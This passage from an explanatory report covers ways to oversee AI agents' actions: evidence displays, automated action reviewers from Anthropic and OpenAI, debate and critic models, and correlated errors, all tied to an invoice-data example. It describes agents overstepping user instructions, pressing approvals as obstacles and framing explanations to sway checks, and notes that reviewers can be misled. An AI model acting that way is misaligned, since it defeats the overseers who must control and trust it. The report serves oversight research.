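A similar display for report.csv could open the file at its first rows, next to the user's restriction and the invoice file the rows came from. The overseer could then scroll through the real file instead of reading a description of it.

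### Evidence without the commentary

Showing people an AI system's reasoning along with the evidence can make them less accurate. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check factual sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict, and different groups saw different parts of its work. The main comparison covers the 280 sentences about which the assistant was least certain, where its verdicts were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

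People were right 69.3 per cent of the time without help and 73.3 per cent with only the search results and quotations. That evidence improved accuracy on sentences the assistant had judged correctly and did not measurably reduce it on the others. When people also saw the reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy on the correctly judged sentences rose further, to 86 per cent, compared with 71 per cent without help. But on sentences the assistant had misjudged, they did significantly worse than people with no help. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing arguments from the assistant did not improve their accuracy either.

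In a later round, after participants had practised, the quotations no longer improved their performance, and a display with the assistant's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made it worse. An overseer who knows the work well may therefore gain little from a curated display. But the results support looking at the rows and log entries before reading the agent's case for sending them.

### Why Anthropic's automated check ignores the agent's explanations

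Anthropic made a similar choice for the second model in Claude Code's auto mode. That model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything the agent has written about its actions, as well as the contents of the files and web pages it has read.

The company hides the agent's text mainly because a persuasive explanation could lead the checking model to make a bad decision. For example, the agent might claim that the user had already implicitly approved an action. Hiding the files and pages protects the check from instructions that attackers plant there.

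Anthropic also tried letting the check read the agent's messages and the results of its tool calls, but this version did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company suspects that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. A version that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions the user had plainly requested. The user's requests were therefore more useful to the check than the agent's justifications.

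This design has a drawback. If an agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. In the invoice example, the check could flag a command that copies whole rows, because its input includes the user's restriction. But its input wouldn't include the vendor's note or the finished file, so it couldn't explain why the agent had copied the rows.

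False alarms were rare in ordinary use. A quick first pass flagged 8.5 per cent of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, and a slower second pass reduced this to 0.4 per cent. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

OpenAI also separates the two roles in Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that training an agent to complete tasks creates pressure to treat an approval requirement as one more obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval and the reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer route in four of the seven, leaving three for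 the user.

An overseer could question an agent carefully about three actions, but would never see the dangerous ones that the reviewer had approved. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of constructed cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead it, and OpenAI does not present it as protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

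These checks are evidence about AI reviewers, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people. Human overseers can also open report.csv after hearing the agent's explanation, but Anthropic's check can't.

### What a critic adds

A second model can also act as a critic that examines a proposal and explains its flaws. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics as a way to produce reward labels, the verdicts on a model's answers that developers use to train it. One model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A second copy of the same model then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct.

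This setup is closer to an approval decision than most debate experiments are, because the first model defended its own answer and the critic was free to agree. The judge could also see the whole problem and the whole solution.

The study scores judges by macro-F1, which prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. For each of the two verdicts, let *P* be the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right, and *R* the share of solutions deserving that verdict that received it. Then:

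F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 95 per cent of solutions were correct, a judge that approved all of them would be 95 per cent accurate but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.49.

On 976 programming problems, with Alibaba's Qwen models in every role, the scores were as follows.

| What the judge saw | Weaker judge | Judge as large as the critic |
|---|---|---|
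| The solution only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and its author's defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A debate, with further arguments from both sides | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The author's defence helped neither judge much. A single critique helped the weaker judge a lot and the stronger one somewhat less, which could already find more of the errors itself. Further argument after the critique made no measurable difference. In preliminary runs, Elasky and colleagues also let the judge ask questions between rounds and found no significant effect on accuracy.

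Debate beat consultancy in three of the five combinations of models tested, mostly because judges stopped endorsing wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked less once they had a critique to read. In one of these, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts examined when there was no critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent, and otherwise tended to summarize the critique.

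All the judges were AI models, and every solution was strictly right or wrong, whereas it is less clear-cut whether a file counts as a "summary". Still, people could easily fail in the same way. An overseer who accepts a critique without looking up the row it mentions gets little more than a second opinion.

### When people read the critiques

The evidence from people is weaker. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports an experiment with 32 graduates and difficult exam questions in mathematics and English. Some judged answers from a smaller or larger Qwen model and were right 53 to 69 per cent of the time, depending on the exam and the model. Others judged the model's own critiques of such answers. Their accuracy was about 2 to 8 percentage points higher in three of the four combinations of exam and model, and 3 points lower in the fourth. Current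 models are far more capable, so their critiques may be much more useful to an overseer.

Programmers at OpenAI already act on critiques from an AI model that reviews every code change proposed inside the company. According to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7 per cent of the model's comments. This figure doesn't measure how often the model was right, because an ignored comment could be a false alarm, a trivial point or a real problem the programmer dismissed.

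OpenAI tuned this reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. That makes sense for code that people can repair later. A critic of an email to an outside auditor should probably object more readily, since a false alarm takes only a minute to check and a disclosure it misses can't be undone.

The reviewer also caught more serious problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. By analogy, a critic checking the action "send report.csv to the auditor" needs to see the user's instruction, the log and the file as well as the action itself.

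A critic's bare verdict may do more harm than a specific objection. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's suggestions adopted 77 per cent of the correct ones and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. People who answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers directly, did not show the same overreliance. A critic could therefore show the overseer a question, such as "Does each row show a single invoice?", and leave the overseer to draw the conclusion.

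### Shared errors and false alarms

A critic helps least when it makes the same mistake as the agent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the errors of more capable models overlap more, even after accounting for the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. Suppose an agent misreads the user's instruction in 50 of 1,000 tasks. A critic that independently misreads 5 per cent of instructions would miss two or three of these errors. One that shared half of the agent's misreadings would miss 25.

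In the invoice example, both models might misread "summary totals" in the same way. Using a different company's model may reduce this risk but may not remove it. Elasky and colleagues found that a copy of the same model could still be a useful critic, because models were better at checking solutions than at writing them. When the critics were wrong, they mostly accepted a bad solution rather than reported a false fault in a good one.

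False alarms become a bigger problem when most of an agent's work is sound. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five models supervise agents that handled tasks such as refunds and stock corrections in a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action, but only once per run. The agents made mistakes but were not trying to harm the shop.

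The supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 runs that were heading for failure, and in 1 to 8 of the 25 that would have succeeded. If only 50 of 1,000 runs were heading for failure, the same rates would produce 38 to 304 false alarms. These figures are rough because the test had so few successful runs.

The interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, but many of those runs still failed. One supervisor, GPT-6.1 Sol, raised it by 45 points when it was told that a run had failed and could study the whole record, but by only 31 points when it had to act during the run. A critic that explains past failures well may therefore be worse at spotting a failure as it happens.

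### Record first, then a critic, then the agent

An overseer could read the agent's records first, then a second model's critique, and then ask the agent only about what remains unclear. This order gives the overseer a chance to notice a problem before reading anyone's argument, and something to compare the agent's answers with.

| Step | What it could contribute to the report.csv decision | Evidence so far |
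|---|---|---|
| Inspect the record | The file contains individual invoices, although the user allowed only totals | Tests with people, including Hossain and colleagues' study of pending actions |
| Hear a critic | An objection that names the rows and quotes the restriction | Clear gains in some tests with AI judges, small and mixed ones with people |
| Ask the agent | Why it copied the rows, which may bring up the vendor's note | No direct test after the other two steps |

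The overseer could refuse this request after the first step. Questions to the agent are more useful when the record is ambiguous. Suppose instead that report.csv contains one total per supplier and a column of unexplained codes. The critic objects that the codes might be invoice numbers, and the log doesn't show what they are. The agent answers that they are supplier numbers, which the overseer can confirm in the supplier list. Asking the agent keeps the overseer from wrongly refusing the request, much as discussion removed false alarms in code inspections.

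Researchers have tested some related combinations. As described earlier, Recchia and colleagues could not confirm a benefit from having people read arguments for both answers before questioning the model. Jain and colleagues accepted an AI checker's verdict when the checker was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people who saw only the evidence. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the checker alone. Neither experiment included all three steps or involved approving an agent's action.

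The sequence would also take time. Suppose an overseer handles ten high-impact requests a day, spends 33 seconds on each record and 20 seconds on each critique, and questions the agent about three of the requests for two minutes each. That takes about 15 minutes a day, compared with about 25 for reading every record and questioning the agent about all ten requests.

The three steps all depend on the log, so one gap in it can weaken all of them. If the software failed to record that the agent had read the invoice file, the overseer would miss it, a critic that relied on the log would probably miss it too, and the overseer couldn't use the log to catch the agent leaving it out. Opening report.csv would still reveal the rows.
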